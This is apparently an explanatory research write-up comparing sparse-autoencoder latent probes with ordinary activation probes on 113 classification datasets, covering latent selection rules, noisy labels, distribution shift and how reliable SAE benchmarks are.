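Kantamneni and colleagues asked whether probes on latents are more useful than probes on the model's ordinary activations. The tasks in their 113 datasets range from detecting the phrase "living room" to deciding whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page. They read activations from the last token of each text, mostly at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B.

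Their SAE probes fit an L1-penalised logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents with the largest absolute mean difference. The larger sets performed better but were harder to interpret. For each width, they used the autoencoder with the highest L0, because in early tests a higher L0 improved the probes and width mattered little.

The baselines used the raw activations, with no limit on the number of coordinates:

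- logistic regression with an L2 penalty;
- logistic regression on principal components, the directions along which activations vary most;
- nearest neighbours, which classifies an example by the labels of similar ones;
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees;
- a small neural network.

Kantamneni and colleagues imitated a researcher who tries several methods and keeps the one with the highest AUC on validation data. Directly comparing the best SAE probe with the best baseline would have been misleading if they had also used the test data to pick those probes. They measured the chosen method's AUC on test data, then repeated the process with SAE probes added to the options. Adding a method can lower the test AUC if the method scores well on validation data but generalises poorly.

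This procedure requires validation data that resemble the test data. The tests with noisy labels and distribution shift therefore compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

| Condition | What they varied | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | up to 1,024 training examples, balanced classes | slightly lower AUC when added; chosen for 14 of 113 datasets |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | no meaningful gain when added |
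| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | no meaningful gain when added |
| Label noise | up to 50% of training labels flipped | worse than logistic regression on average |
| Distribution shift | 8 datasets with altered test examples | often worse than logistic regression |

The scarce-data result partly reflects how Kantamneni and colleagues broke ties. With only a few examples, several methods often had perfect validation scores, and in those cases they chose an SAE probe. They repeated every condition except distribution shift on Llama 3.1 8B and again found no advantage for latents.

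Even so, inspecting the selected latents revealed flaws in the datasets. One latent separated human from AI-written text with an AUC of 0.82, although it responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts in a space. Logistic regression could also reveal this flaw when the researchers ran it on other text and looked at the highest-scoring tokens. In their summary, lead authors Subhash and Josh say that existing tools for latents make such flaws considerably easier to find.

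Very small sets of latents did best in one test. In a grammar dataset, the majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels. On the disputed sentences, a single latent matched the vote most often, followed by a probe with 128 latents and then logistic regression. All three classifiers were fitted or chosen using the original labels, but a single latent has less capacity to fit errors in those labels.

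### Whether the selection rule explains the shortfall

Mean difference could have discarded useful latents in these experiments. At a width of 1 million, it kept at most 128 latents, or about 0.01%, before the L1 probe was fitted. By comparison, the initial filter in the largest Pythia model kept about 6% of each layer's neurons. Kantamneni and colleagues did not compare mean difference with another selection rule at the same k, so their results don't show how much the choice of rule matters.

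The gap between the two kinds of probe has at least three possible sources. The autoencoder does not reconstruct activations perfectly, so even the full set of latents may lack some information. Limiting the probe to k latents removes more, whichever selection rule is used, and a rule that chooses those latents poorly could remove more still.

In a test that used up to 512 latents, performance rose fairly smoothly with k on most datasets, so small sets left out useful information. This could be because concepts are spread over many latents or because mean difference ranks some of the best latents too low.

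The study also tried removing latents on three of the datasets with altered test examples, using a language model to rank the top eight latents by relevance based on their descriptions. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised AUC on the altered examples by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for a question-answering task. Both gains were much smaller than the losses from the change in distribution. The third task, identifying politicians, appeared to require all eight latents.

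In the "living room" task, the best latent had a validation AUC of 1.0 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations, because it did not respond to the French phrase. None of the other seven latents exceeded 0.65. A latent that responds only to French would have no gap between classes in English training data, so no selection method that uses only that data could identify it as useful.

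Changing which tokens the probes could use had a larger effect than pruning. On 60 datasets, SAE probes beat the baseline in 2.2% of cases when both used the last token, and in 19.6% when the SAE probes used each latent's maximum over all tokens. Much of this apparent advantage came from giving the SAE probes more of the text, since the figure fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also combine information across tokens, using a probe that learned how much weight to give each one.

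Replacing mean difference with L1 weights might not help at the set sizes Kantamneni and colleagues used (k = 16 and 128), because L1's advantage in *From Isolation to Entanglement* had generally disappeared by k = 10. But the two studies used different models and data, and the results don't rule out a gain from forward selection or matching pursuit.

An L1 probe on all the latents would help distinguish between the explanations for the gap. If it matched the baselines, the latents would contain the information, and the gap would come from the limit on k or the selection rule. Comparing several rules at the same k would then isolate the effect of the rule. Kantamneni and colleagues cite work by Gallifant and colleagues in which probes on all latents beat baselines. But that work also combined tokens and converted latents to zeros and ones, while its baselines used a single token. When Kantamneni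 and colleagues tried the same conversion on 128 latents, performance fell.

### Measuring small differences between rules

Comparing selection rules requires a benchmark with little random variation. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran SAEBench's tests five times on the same autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, changing only the random seed. SAEBench now includes a version of sparse probing that uses the 113 datasets and an L1 probe whose penalty is set by cross-validation. This table shows how much the scores of two single runs must differ for Chanin to consider the difference reliable at the 95% level.

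| Test | k | Average accuracy | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, five datasets | 1 | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Original, five datasets | 5 | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| 113 datasets | 1 | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| 113 datasets | 5 | 0.800 | 0.008 |

On the Pythia models, the best and worst of the five selection methods differed by 0.014 in F1 at k = 1. F1 and accuracy are different measures, but an accuracy gap of that size would be too small to distinguish from noise in one run of the original test. The larger suite could detect it. The 113-dataset version was the most reliable test in Chanin's audit, but it still separated variants of the same autoencoder design poorly.

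Chanin also used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, so a latent can be checked against the feature it should represent. The audit compared autoencoders and benchmarks, but the same data could test whether a selection rule finds the right latents. Such a test would need small sets of latents, because with 16 latents, accuracy on features the autoencoders were expected to learn exceeded 99% for almost every trained autoencoder, leaving little room for a better rule to improve it.
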